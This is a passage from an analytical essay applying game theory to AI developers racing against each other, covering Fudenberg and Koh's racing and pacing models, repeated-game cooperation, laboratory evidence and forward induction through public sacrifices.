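Moving in sequence doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma. At p = 0.4, the follower earns 72.96 by racing against a Safe leader and 59 by also playing Safe. The leader therefore expects 5.4 from Safe and 40.8 from Unsafe, so it races. In chicken, the follower does best by choosing the opposite of the leader's move, so the leader races and the follower plays Safe. A public pause by the leading developer could thus lead both developers to play Safe in a stag hunt, but it would achieve nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, and in chicken it would let the rival race alone.

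The leader has to trust the follower to respond sensibly, but it needs less trust than if both chose at once. Suppose the follower may be a company that races whatever the leader does. At p = 0.6, the leader does better with Safe if it believes the follower is more than 41 per cent likely to be sensible, compared with a switching belief of 68 per cent in the simultaneous game. The threshold is lower because the leader can't race alone, since even a sensible follower will race if the leader does.

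The follower also has to see the leader's choice. Suppose it relies on an inspection report that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader is racing, it will dismiss a report of Safe as an error and race, and a leader that expects this will race as well. Joint racing is then an equilibrium again, and subgame perfection can't exclude it, because the follower can't tell for sure from the report which choice the leader made. But this equilibrium is fragile. If the follower initially believed there was even a 2.1 per cent chance that the leader would choose Safe, it would respond to a report of Safe by choosing Safe.

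A more serious weakness is that the follower has only two strategies. As in the four-strategy version of the race, playing Unsafe just once is enough to beat a company committed to Safe. The leader would then earn only 8.6, so it would do better to race from the start. Committing to caution is therefore not enough if the leader can't respond to its rival's later moves.

### Racing to Ruin

Fudenberg and Koh allow both firms to respond throughout the race. The firms develop a technology at the same constant speed, and each can stop at any time but can't start again. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. As long as either firm is developing, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good. The disaster rate depends only on the more advanced firm's technology and stays constant or rises as that technology advances. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is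 over, and they keep earning from what they have built.

If a firm's rival has already stopped, the firm can raise all its future profits by some percentage by developing a little longer, but it risks losing them. It continues as long as the growth rate of its profits is higher than the disaster rate.

This rule gives two stopping points, a floor and a ceiling. The floor is where a monopolist would stop, that is, a firm whose rival never made any progress. The ceiling is where a firm would stop if it were level with its rival and always believed, wrongly, that the rival was about to stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the most advanced technology reached in every subgame perfect equilibrium lies between the floor and the ceiling.

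No equilibrium passes the ceiling. Suppose both firms reach it while still developing. If one stops, further progress is no longer worth the risk to the other, which stops at once, so either firm can bring about a joint stop. A firm that continues does best if its rival stands still, but at the ceiling even that outcome doesn't justify the risk. Each firm therefore stops, whatever it expects its rival to do next.

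The argument for the floor is that in this model a rival's progress never reduces the percentage gain a firm gets from its own progress. The last firm to stop therefore has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would. The two firms also cannot plan to stop together before the floor, because each would gain by continuing alone after the other stopped.

Beyond the ceiling, the firms are in a stag hunt. Racing forever is still a Nash equilibrium, because a firm gains nothing by stopping if its rival would keep racing regardless. But a firm that sees its rival stop does better to stop too, so subgame perfection rules this equilibrium out.

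Stopping at the ceiling can still be very dangerous. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the prize grows by 30 per cent per unit of technology, while the disaster rate starts at 0.2 and grows by 40 per cent per unit. If the firms always split the prize equally, the floor and ceiling are both 1.01 units, and the chance of a disaster by then is 22 per cent. If a one-unit lead instead gives a firm 73 per cent of the prize, the floor is 1.91 units, with a 44 per cent chance of a disaster by then, and the ceiling is 3.47 units, with a 78 per cent chance.

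There can be more than one equilibrium between the floor and the ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh show that the firms either stop together at the ceiling or stop at different times before it. They also construct an equilibrium in which a designated firm stops first. With the 73 per cent share, that firm waits until the ceiling and its rival stops with it, so choosing who goes first doesn't make the race shorter. In another example, where technology lowers production costs, the choice of equilibrium hardly matters. The chance of disaster is 23 per cent at the floor of 0.51 units and 25 per cent at the ceiling of 0.59 units.

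### Stops that can be undone and dangers that remain

The ceiling depends on stops being permanent. If a firm can resume development, its rival's threat to resume as well can sustain a race beyond the ceiling. Similar threats can support an efficient stop before the ceiling, because a firm that breaks the pause would set off a new race. Fudenberg and Koh leave this case to later work, but it is probably more realistic for AI, since a company that pauses a training run can usually restart it. When pauses are reversible, how much firms value the future matters, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

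The danger may also persist after development ends, for instance if the most advanced system stays in use. Stopping then prevents only further increases in risk. If λ is the disaster rate, λ′ the speed at which it is rising and r the discount rate, a firm facing a stopped rival continues as long as its profits grow faster than

λ′/(r + λ).

In the example where a one-unit lead brings 73 per cent of the prize, this expression stays below 0.4. A firm level with a stopped rival could raise its profits at a rate of 0.8 by continuing alone, however far both had come, so the ceiling disappears. Greater danger also makes firms race longer in this version, because they have less of a future to protect. Higher risk discourages racing in the two-strategy race game and in Fudenberg and Koh's main model, so a modeller who assumes that the danger ends with development may get the direction of this effect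 wrong.

### When a stop takes time to notice

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. During that delay, a firm that stops first falls behind its rival and still faces the danger from the rival's progress.

In the paper's main example, a firm's own progress makes its profits grow by 50 per cent per unit of time, and its rival's progress shrinks them by 25 per cent. The disaster rate is constant at 1 and the discount rate is 10 per cent. (A condition the paper states for this case requires a discount rate above 25 per cent, but none of the formulas used here depends on that condition.) If the unit of time is a year, stopping together is worth 10 years of current profits to each firm. Racing for ever is worth 1.18 years, and stopping beside a rival that never stops is worth 0.74.

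With these values, racing for ever is an equilibrium if the average delay is at least 15 years. An immediate joint stop is also an equilibrium in that case, so slow detection brings back the two equilibria that perfect observation had reduced to one. With a shorter delay, every equilibrium ends the race at some point. In general, racing for ever is an equilibrium if the rate of detection, which is 1 divided by the average delay, is no higher than

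ra/(λ − a + b),

where a is the growth in profits from a firm's own progress and b is the loss from its rival's. If the disaster rate were 0.6 instead of 1, the critical delay would fall from 15 years to 7. More dangerous technology therefore makes cooperation possible with slower detection.

A critical delay measured in years is less reassuring than it seems because it depends on how much better a joint stop is than a race in this example. That gap is large enough to make stopping first worthwhile even if there is only a small chance that the rival will notice before a disaster.

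When detection is faster, each firm would instead like to stop second, because it gains a small lead before it learns that the other has stopped. This creates a war of attrition, in which each firm waits for the other to stop first. With the values above and fast detection, the lead is worth about as much as a firm loses when both keep racing for one average detection delay, so neither has reason to hold out much longer than that.

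Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that the expected overshoot beyond the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay. Their proof assumes that a rival's progress never stops hurting and that the disaster rate has an upper limit, so it doesn't cover the earlier example in which the danger grows exponentially. Their bound applies to the example with a constant disaster rate only if the average delay is below about 20 days.

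### Doubts about the rival

The last step is to drop the assumption that each firm is certain its rival is rational. Each firm now assigns some probability to its rival being a "crazy" type that never stops, and "trust" is the probability it assigns to its rival being rational. The firms can stop safely in two ways, each requiring a different minimum level of trust.

One firm can stop first and hope that its rival will follow after detecting the pause. If the rival is crazy, it will keep going, and the first firm will have given up its progress for nothing. Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive because a rational rival responds sooner.

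Both firms can also stop at the same agreed moment, but each is then tempted to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. Waiting for proof leaves a firm better off if its rival is crazy, since it hasn't stopped alone. If the rival is rational and has stopped, the firm loses something by racing unnecessarily until it finds out, though it loses less when detection is faster. With an average detection delay of four years, waiting for proof from a rival that has stopped is worth 4.1 years of profits, against 10 for stopping as agreed. With a delay of six months, it is worth 8.1. If both firms wait for proof, neither gets it, so both keep racing.

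The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to the same example.

| Average detection delay | Every equilibrium races for ever if trust is below | Stopping and racing are both equilibria if trust is between |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 6.9% and 30.1% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 8.7% and 17.4% |
| 1 year | 11.1% | No such range |
| 6 months | 7.9% | No such range |
| 1 month | 5.2% | No such range |
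| None | 4.7% | No such range |

The first two rows have three zones of trust. In the lowest zone, neither way of stopping works and disaster is certain. In the middle zone, rational firms may stop immediately, but racing to disaster is also an equilibrium because no firm wants to stop first. In the highest zone, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival is likely enough to follow, so a certain race to disaster is no longer an equilibrium, although some risk of such a race remains. With a two-year delay and 50 per cent trust, the chance that two rational firms race for ever is at most 4.4 per cent.

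Faster detection can therefore rule out an early stop at first, then make it possible again as the delay shrinks further. Suppose trust is 8.3 per cent. With a four-year detection delay, an agreed immediate stop is an equilibrium. Once the delay falls below about 2.3 years, waiting for proof becomes too tempting, and in every equilibrium the firms race to disaster. Stopping becomes possible again when the delay falls below about seven months, because the risk of going first is then small enough for a firm to accept. At this level of trust, a monitoring agreement that shortened the delay from four years to one would make matters worse, while one that shortened it to a month would help.

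These levels of trust are low because the technology in the example is extremely dangerous. With a two-year delay, racing continues for ever in every equilibrium if trust is below 8.7 per cent at a disaster rate of 1, or below 38 per cent at a rate of 0.6.

A developer can be "crazy" in this sense and still be rational, because a company whose leaders think the risk is small would also carry on after its rival had stopped. Trust therefore includes confidence that the rival takes the danger seriously, and public disagreement about AI risk could reduce that trust even between well-run companies.

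### How far people reason backwards

The usual justification for backward induction is a theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann, which *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) presents. The theorem covers finite games in which players can see all earlier moves and there are no relevant ties in the payoffs. If the players' rationality is common knowledge in such a game, play follows backward induction. A fact is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end.

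Fudenberg and Koh also assume common knowledge of rationality, but with two firms and perfect observation, the argument for the ceiling holds under much weaker assumptions. Each firm has to be rational and to believe that its rival would stop once left alone in the race, but it doesn't need to know what the rival believes about it. The same is true of the leader in the two-strategy race game.

Experiments cast doubt on subgame perfection as a prediction of behavior when the chain of reasoning is long. The standard test is the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to take the larger part of a pot or to pass and let the pot grow. The player with the last turn would take the larger part, so the player before should take it first, and so on back to the first move. Backward induction therefore predicts that the first player takes the larger part at once. *Bounded rationality for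 relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) calls this a poor predictor of what people do. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) reports that in games of about ten moves or more, people overwhelmingly pass at their first opportunity. They also stop later in longer games.

*Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) reports that Robert Rosenthal introduced the centipede game in 1981 to show how counter-intuitive backward induction can be, and that researchers have since proposed several theories of why people depart from it. The explanation matters for AI races. Centipede players may pass because they hope the other will cooperate, since both can end up richer if they keep passing. Two firms have no comparable reason to continue beyond the ceiling, because both become worse off in expectation if they do. The centipede results are therefore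 better evidence about long chains of reasoning and the appeal of shared gains than about whether a developer would stop after seeing its only rival stop.

Fudenberg and Koh's argument for the ceiling extends to any number of firms, but with more than two, the first to stop must expect the second to anticipate the third's response, and so on. The leader also needs more confidence in each follower as the number of companies grows. Suppose several companies play the two-strategy race game one after another at p = 0.6, and a single Unsafe company spoils the result for the careful ones. With one follower, the leader needs 41 per cent confidence that the follower will respond sensibly. With five companies in all, the leader needs about 80 per cent confidence in each of the other four, and with ten it needs about 90 per cent in each of the other nine.

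## Repeated and continuous races: how many equilibria patience allows

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can't start again, which limits what either firm can threaten. If developers can change course as often as they like, each can make its future behaviour depend on what the other has done. Caution can then be an equilibrium even in a prisoner's dilemma, as can racing and many arrangements in between.

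### The folk theorem

Suppose the two companies play the whole two-strategy race repeatedly, and each learns after every race what the other chose. After each race, another follows with probability δ. At p = 0.4, a single race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company earns 59 if both play Safe and 40.8 if both race. If only one races, it earns 72.96 and the other earns 5.4.

Under a strategy known as grim trigger, a company plays Safe until anyone plays Unsafe, and then plays Unsafe for ever. If both companies use it, one that breaks the arrangement gains 13.96 in that race and loses 18.2 in every later one. Breaking it doesn't pay if δ is at least

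13.96/(13.96 + 18.2) = 0.434.

The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that always races. Joint safety is therefore subgame perfect when δ is above 0.434. But permanent racing is also subgame perfect, whatever the value of δ.

The folk theorem generalises this. If players are patient enough, each combination of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives every player more than it could guarantee itself is the outcome of some subgame perfect equilibrium. At p = 0.4, each company can guarantee itself 40.8 by racing. Patient companies could therefore also settle on an arrangement in which both play Safe in three races out of four and the same company races alone in the fourth. The company that races alone would average 62.5 and the other 45.6, which the other would accept because a permanent race is worse.

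With patient players, then, subgame perfection hardly narrows the forecast. The economist Jean Tirole called this multiplicity "an embarrassment of riches".

### Strategies that ignore the past

Many modellers reduce the number of equilibria by allowing only Markov strategies, which depend on the current state of the game and not on how the players reached it. A subgame perfect equilibrium in Markov strategies is called a Markov perfect equilibrium.

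In the repeated race, nothing carries over from one race to the next, so the state is always the same and a Markov strategy can't punish a company for what it did in an earlier race. At p = 0.4, permanent racing is the only Markov perfect equilibrium, however patient the companies are. Restricting the model to Markov strategies rules out the additional equilibria that repetition allows, so a modeller who does this has in effect assumed that the companies will race.

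Restricting players to Markov strategies is still reasonable, because these strategies are simple and don't require players to agree on which past events deserve punishment. But the payoffs don't rule out other strategies, so the restriction is a selection rule like the others.

It matters less when past behaviour affects developers' current positions. A developer that raced last year is ahead this year, and a rival can respond to that lead without remembering how it arose.

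### Pacing the frontier

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh's second paper, is a model of this kind. It addresses Dario Amodei's September 2026 call to slow AI capabilities development so that safety research and institutions can catch up.

Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment, and a firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or institutional preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. While it is above the threshold, a disaster can occur that would permanently end both firms' profits, with a hazard rate that is constant or rises with the firm's distance above the threshold. Unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, a pause can end at any time, and the danger persists during a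 pause until the threshold catches up with the more capable firm.

A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Development costs nothing. Firms discount the future at rate r, which is larger than α − β.

The paper compares two strategy profiles. In the racing profile, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing profile, firms that are level race up to the safety threshold and then advance with it at speed g. If they are somewhat above the threshold, they pause until it catches up, but if they are too far above it, they race forever. A firm that is behind always races, and the leader plays its best response.

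If both firms pace from the threshold, their profits grow at g(α − β), so each firm's future is worth 1/[r − g(α − β)] times its current profit. If both race, it is worth 1/[r − (α − β) + h], where h is the effective hazard, the constant hazard rate that would make racing worth as much as it actually is. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if

h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Below this cutoff, lasting joint pacing can't be an equilibrium. A firm that races from a tie sets the frontier, so it faces the same danger as in a joint race, and its rival can't get ahead of it. The firm can therefore guarantee itself the value of joint racing whatever the rival does.

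The second cutoff concerns a leader at the safety threshold whose rival always races. While the leader paces, it faces no danger, and its profits grow at gα − β. Pacing for a while before racing again pays if 1/(r + β − gα) is more than the value of racing, which means

h > (1 − g)α.

A firm that slows down from full speed to g loses (1 − g)α in profit growth. If its rival slows down too, the firm regains (1 − g)β. The two cutoffs are thus the net profit growth a firm loses when both firms slow down and the amount it loses when it slows down alone.

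In the paper's main example, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Markov perfect equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but no lasting joint pacing |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not the racing profile |

The range with both equilibria is (1 − g)β wide. If one firm's progress did not hurt the other, the range would vanish.

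Even above the upper cutoff, racing from a tie remains a Nash equilibrium. If one of the tied firms slows down alone, it only falls behind, because its rival then determines both the frontier and the danger. But the racing profile also requires a firm with a lead to keep racing, and that firm would do better to slow down for a while. Subgame perfection therefore rules out the profile, as it ruled out racing beyond the ceiling in *Racing to Ruin*.

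Patience matters less than the folk theorem might suggest. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, neither condition depends on r. If the hazard rises with distance, patience favours pacing because the danger is greatest late in a race.

Faster safety progress also favours pacing, but it can't eliminate the racing equilibrium by itself. Suppose the hazard is κ times the distance above safety. With the example's other values, racing is an equilibrium for κ up to about 7.5 when g is one half, and up to 4 when g is almost 1. When safety advances nearly as fast as the firms can, racing firms pull ahead of it slowly, so the hazard builds up slowly too.

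### The same slowdown against two rivals

The example sets κ at about 6.4, which gives an effective hazard of 0.9 and places it between the cutoffs. Joint pacing is worth 0.40 and joint racing 0.345, so both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing.

Suppose one firm is at the safety threshold and its rival is 0.1 units behind. If the leader races, it gets 0.3448 per unit of its current profit. If it paces, the rival needs 0.2 units of time to catch up, and during that time the leader's profits stay flat, because its own progress and its rival's cancel out. This safe interval is worth (1 − e^−0.6)/3, or 0.1504. What follows depends on the rival. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has to resume, and its total is

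0.1504 + 0.5488 × 0.3448 = 0.3396,

slightly less than from racing at once. If the rival paces after catching up, the last factor is 0.40 and the total is 0.3699. A leader should therefore slow down if it thinks the rival is more than 17 per cent likely to pace.

That is much less confidence than the two-strategy race required at p = 0.6, but the confidence required rises quickly with the size of the lead. With a lead of 0.2 units, the leader has to be 48 per cent sure. Above 0.29, it would rather race for ever than slow down at once, even if it knew that the rival would pace.

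The pacing equilibrium also does not always make level firms cautious. In the example, they stop waiting once they are about 0.64 units above the threshold, where safety would take 1.3 units of time to catch up. In this model, an industry far beyond safe limits has less reason to pause than one that has just crossed them.

In continuous time, the same strategies can allow more than one path, so the modeler must also choose how to evaluate them. Suppose both firms race except when they are exactly at the threshold, where they pace. When they reach it, they may stay there, but they may also pass straight through, because what they do at a single instant has no effect on their capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm value a strategy profile by the best path it allows, and they count a path as an equilibrium outcome only if it is best for both firms.

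### Every equilibrium at once

Fudenberg and Koh also derive results for all subgame perfect equilibria, including those in which firms respond to the whole history. Starting from a tie at the safety threshold, permanent racing is the only outcome if h is below the lower cutoff and

r + h > (α² + β²)/(α − β).

Each firm can guarantee itself the value of joint racing, so together they must get at least twice that. Under these conditions, no other path yields as much in total. With α = 2 and β = 1, the right-hand side is 5, so a discount rate of 5 and a hazard of 0.4 are enough. At the example's discount rate of 3, the result doesn't apply, although a low hazard still rules out permanent pacing.

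Their next result limits the probability of disaster by any given date, if r is above α and g is above one half. A firm can always pause. Its rival then has its own profits to protect, so it will avoid responses that make disaster too likely, which also protects the firm that paused. Pausing therefore guarantees a minimum payoff, which may exceed the value of racing. Each firm can also count on that guarantee later in the game, which makes pausing safer now and raises the minimum. Repeating the argument gives a minimum payoff that every equilibrium must provide. Since a disaster destroys profits, an equilibrium in which disaster is too likely could not provide it.

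Between the cutoffs, some equilibria are better for both firms than pacing, but they are not safer. The proof covers a constant hazard λ with r + λ below α. The firms take turns, one racing while the other waits, and any departure leads to permanent racing. Suppose α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2, r = 1.2 and λ = 0.6. Pacing is then worth 1.43 to each firm, and taking turns is worth more than 5. But the first turn in the proof lasts four units of time and carries a 91 per cent chance of disaster. The firms accept this because their profits grow exponentially without limit, which makes even a small chance of survival very valuable. No real firm faces such profits, but the result shows that payoff dominance need not favour caution once firms have more than two strategies. The payoffs also leave out harm to anyone but the firms.

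Fudenberg and Koh also allow more general profit functions and use a grim trigger, under which both firms pace until one deviates and then race forever. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, permanent pacing is an equilibrium exactly when each firm prefers it to joint racing at every capability level they will reach. With exponential profits, this condition gives the lower cutoff again. The Markov restriction therefore doesn't rule out any permanent pacing here, although it ruled out all cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

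Instead of choosing one equilibrium, an analyst can look for results that hold for all of them. Such results do not depend on what the firms expect of each other. For example, the fine of 21.8 removed the racing equilibrium from the two-strategy race whatever the firms expected. But results for all equilibria may leave a wide range of outcomes. In the example with an effective hazard of 0.9, the probability of disaster within one unit of time is zero if the firms pace and 80 per cent if they race. Both are equilibria, so any range that is valid for all equilibria must include both figures.

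### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies usually have more capable models in-house than on the market. In the last version of the model, a firm's progress becomes visible and affects profits and danger only after a fixed lag. A firm that starts racing can build a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

The solution concept here is Nash equilibrium. Joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag, and whether pacing is also one depends on the hazard. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to the example's other values, with a constant hazard above the threshold.

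| Hazard | Value of joint racing (pacing: 0.40) | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | 0.333 or less | Any |

The paper does not tie its unit of time to the calendar. If a discount rate of 3 means 30 per cent a year, the unit is ten years. Pacing then survives a lag of six years at a hazard of 0.9, but at 0.6 the lag must be less than eleven months. At a hazard of 1 or more, the danger alone deters a firm from racing ahead of a rival that paces, so pacing needs no monitoring. Transparency about internal models, for instance through outside evaluators, therefore matters most when the danger is moderate.

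### Repeated games in the laboratory

Experimenters imitate an open-ended future by telling subjects the probability δ that the same pair will play another round. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette 2016; journal version 2018) pools data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, with 2,415 subjects and 32 combinations of payoffs and δ.

Let t be the gain from defecting against a cooperator and ℓ the loss from cooperating with a defector, both as multiples of the payoff difference between joint cooperation and joint defection. Cooperation can be a subgame perfect equilibrium if δ is at least t/(1 + t). It is also risk-dominant if δ is at least (t + ℓ)/(1 + t + ℓ), meaning that grim trigger does at least as well as permanent defection against an opponent equally likely to play either. Only the second threshold depends on the loss from cooperating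 with a defector.

The next table gives the percentage of subjects who cooperated in the first round of a repeated game. Subjects played many such games, usually with a new partner each time.

| Repeated game | Cooperation not an equilibrium | Cooperation an equilibrium | Cooperation not risk-dominant | Cooperation risk-dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 34 | 51 | 36 | 54 |
| 7th | 14 | 49 | 16 | 56 |
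| 15th | 17 | 53 | 20 | 63 |

Both conditions help predict cooperation, but risk dominance does so better. Dal Bó and Fréchette found about as little cooperation as in one-shot games when cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant. This contradicts the common assumption that players will cooperate whenever an equilibrium allows it.

Risk dominance is not sufficient for cooperation either. Cooperation was risk-dominant in two sets of games with δ = 0.875, but by the seventh game 86 per cent of subjects cooperated in one set and only about a third in the other, where ℓ was ten times as large. Cooperation became common only when it was worthwhile even for a player with little confidence that the partner would cooperate.

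Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had already derived a stricter threshold for δ from a set of axioms and found that it predicted behaviour well. In their treatments with δ = 0.75 and t = 1, raising ℓ from 1 to 8 leaves the equilibrium threshold at 0.5 but lifts the risk-dominance threshold from 0.67 to 0.9. Very few subjects cooperated when ℓ was 8.

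It is less certain why the stricter threshold works. Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, shows that above this threshold there is also an equilibrium in which players cooperate after joint cooperation, defect after joint defection and otherwise randomise. This equilibrium survives small changes in payoffs and imperfect monitoring, so the threshold may work for some reason other than doubt about the partner. In reply to a later version of his argument, Dal Bó and Fréchette report that five simple strategies without randomisation account for most of the play in all 32 treatments.

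In the repeated two-strategy race at p = 0.4, t is 0.77 and ℓ is 1.95. Joint safety is an equilibrium from δ = 0.434 but risk-dominant only from 0.731. If the probability of another race were 60 per cent, joint safety would therefore be an equilibrium, but the experiments suggest that companies would mostly race. Less repetition is needed at p = 0.6, where a single race is a stag hunt with racing as the risk-dominant choice. Grim trigger becomes risk-dominant when the probability of another race is only 26.5 per cent, because a company that trusts the wrong rival loses 21.8 once, while the gains from successful coordination recur.

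These patterns emerged as players gained experience. In games where t and ℓ are both one half, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent in the first repeated game, but from 20 to 81 per cent in the fifteenth. *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) proposes a different critical value of δ for players who can talk before they choose their strategies, and reports that it helps predict cooperation in the laboratory.

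People punish defection, as the theory requires, but often less harshly than grim trigger. Dal Bó and Fréchette report strategies for 17 treatments, and in 15 of them most are permanent defection, grim trigger or tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. When they asked subjects to specify a strategy for games with δ = 0.9, 39 per cent chose tit-for-tat and 17 per cent grim trigger. Tit-for-tat resumes cooperating once the partner has cooperated for one round, and it isn't subgame perfect.

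## Forward induction and renegotiation

Subgame perfection requires plans to be sensible from each point of the game onwards. It does not require a company to infer anything from its rival's earlier moves. Forward induction adds this requirement. Subgame perfection also does not account for the chance that both companies will call off a punishment that hurts them both, which renegotiation-proofness does.

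### Giving up a sure profit

Suppose one company can stay out of the two-strategy race at p = 0.6 and earn a sure 50, perhaps by selling its existing products. If it enters, both companies choose at the same time, as before. Entering and then playing Unsafe pays at most 48.64, so a company that planned to race would have done better to stay out. A rival that sees the company enter can conclude that it intends to play Safe, and the rival's best response is to play Safe too. The company expects this, so it enters and both earn 59.

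Kohlberg and Mertens introduced this reasoning, called forward induction, in 1986, and van Damme developed it further in 1989. Harsanyi and Selten's theory leads to the opposite result. Van Damme explains in *Signaling and Forward Induction in a Market Entry Context* (1990) that players in that theory infer nothing from an unexpected move. The race after entry is then an ordinary stag hunt in which racing is risk-dominant and yields 27.2, so the company stays out and takes the 50.

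If the sure profit is 45, racing could earn a company more than that only against a rival that is likely to play Safe, but against such a rival the company would earn even more by playing Safe itself. Racing is the better choice only if the company puts the chance of a Safe rival below 0.678, and its expected profit is then less than 41.73. Giving up any sure profit above 41.73 therefore still suggests that the company will play Safe.

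When staying out pays a sure 40, this argument fails, because a company that puts the chance of a Safe rival between 60 and 68 per cent does best to enter and race. A weaker version of forward induction considers only what each equilibrium pays. It rules out joint racing, which pays 27.2, but leaves both joint safety, which pays 59, and the mixed equilibrium, which pays 41.73, as reasons to enter.

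A stricter test that van Damme describes even points to racing. Under this test, players attribute a surprising move to whoever gains from it most easily. Van Damme applies the test to different types of firm, but it also works for different plans. With 40 at stake, entering to race is worthwhile if the rival plays Safe with a probability above 0.597, while entering to play Safe requires a probability above 0.646. The rival should therefore expect an entrant to race, and the company stays out.

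### Destroying value in public

A company without an outside option could instead destroy some of its own wealth before the race, which game theorists call burning money. Ben-Porath and Dekel (1992), in *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice*, studied games in which one player can do this in front of the other.

Suppose the company can destroy 22. If it did and then raced, it would earn at most 26.64, less than the 27.2 it can secure by racing without destroying anything. The rival therefore expects a company that has destroyed 22 to play Safe, and the company can count on 59 − 22 = 37. A company that destroys nothing must be hoping for more than 37. It could be hoping for joint safety or for the 48.64 from racing against a Safe rival, so the elimination stops there. Even so, a joint race with certainty is no longer an equilibrium outcome, because the company would rather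 destroy 22 and earn 37.

The argument goes further if the company can choose how much to destroy. The table works through it in steps of 10.

| Amount destroyed | Most that racing could then pay | Payoff already secure | Payoff secure once the rival expects Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18.64 | 27.2 | 29 |
| 20 | 28.64 | 29 | 39 |
| 10 | 38.64 | 39 | 49 |
| 0 | 48.64 | 49 | 59 |

In each row, racing gives the company a lower payoff than it can already secure, so the rival expects it to play Safe. In the last row, the company destroys nothing and both play Safe. Ben-Porath and Dekel prove that the option to destroy some of its own payoff is enough to give a player its favourite outcome, provided that outcome is a strict equilibrium and the steps are small. In the race game, steps below 10.36 are small enough.

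An option to destroy a single amount can also be enough. If the company destroys 15 and its beliefs then lead it to race, it expects at most 26.73, again less than 27.2. Destroying 15 therefore secures 44. This is more than the 41.73 the company could expect if it destroyed nothing and preferred to race, so that plan is eliminated too. An option to destroy 15 leads to joint safety without the company having to destroy anything, while an option to destroy 22 doesn't, because destroying that much would leave the company with too little.

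These results depend on only one company being able to make the sacrifice. Ben-Porath and Dekel describe a stag hunt in which both players can burn money at the same time. An outcome in which both burn money and then fail to cooperate survives the elimination, because each may think that cooperation will follow only if it alone makes the sacrifice. The other player can counter a signal about future actions in this way, but not a signal about something the sender can't change, such as its costs. Since any large AI developer can make a public sacrifice, the one-sided result is a weak basis for predicting caution.

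### Outside options and burned money in the laboratory

Experiments suggest that people understand forward induction but often don't trust others to follow it. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993), in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, let one player choose between a sure payoff and a game in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different equilibria. Offering the sure payoff changed how people played, but the support for forward induction was limited. Part of the effect came from the asymmetry between the players, which made one equilibrium a focal point. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023) reanalyses these data and finds that 8 per cent of the players who had to interpret the first move did not use forward induction at the depth of reasoning where it matters.

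The race game at p = 0.6 is closer to an experiment by Balkenborg and Nagel (2016), in which forward induction conflicted with a risk-dominant equilibrium. Harsanyi and Selten's solution fitted the results much better than forward induction did. On that evidence, a company offered a sure 50 would probably take it. Doubt about the other player may not be the only reason, since several theories of fairness also predict that forward induction would play no role there.

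Burning money requires longer chains of reasoning than giving up an outside option, and it has worked less reliably. Huck and Müller (2005), in *Burning money and (pseudo) first-mover advantages*, found no advantage for the player who could burn money when they presented the game as a table of payoffs. That player did better when they presented it as a sequence of moves, but apparently because of moving first rather than forward induction. In a 2017 experiment by Blume and colleagues, burning money worked when players could also say what they intended to do, but players used it far less when its cost rose even slightly.

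Burning money has been more successful when experimenters drew the game as a picture and trained the subjects first. Players burned money in more than a third of the rounds, and those who did were more likely to get their preferred outcome. This advantage disappeared when players couldn't tell in advance which of their choices would burn money, so the other players couldn't interpret it as a deliberate signal.

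An established position can also outweigh forward induction. In Brandts, Cabrales and Charness's (2007) experiments on capacity investment, forward induction affected most participants' behaviour, but incumbents tended to keep the market even in a game where it predicted an advantage for the entrant.

A sacrifice may also work simply because people avoid choices that would leave them with a loss. At p = 0.6, if both companies had to pay a fee of 30 before the race, each would end up with −2.8 if both raced and 29 if both chose Safe. The fee doesn't change which choice is the better reply, and companies can't signal their intentions by paying it because it is compulsory, but it might still move people towards Safe.

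### What a developer's sacrifice would signal

Turning down a large sure payoff suggests that a company will be cautious only if caution leads to its best outcome, as it does at p = 0.6, where joint safety has the highest payoff. At p = 0.4, racing alone yields 72.96 and joint safety only 59, so a company that turned down a sure 65 could only be hoping to race alone. A rival that doesn't know which risk estimate the company believes can't tell whether it intends to be cautious or to race. Forward induction therefore works best between developers that already agree about the risk.

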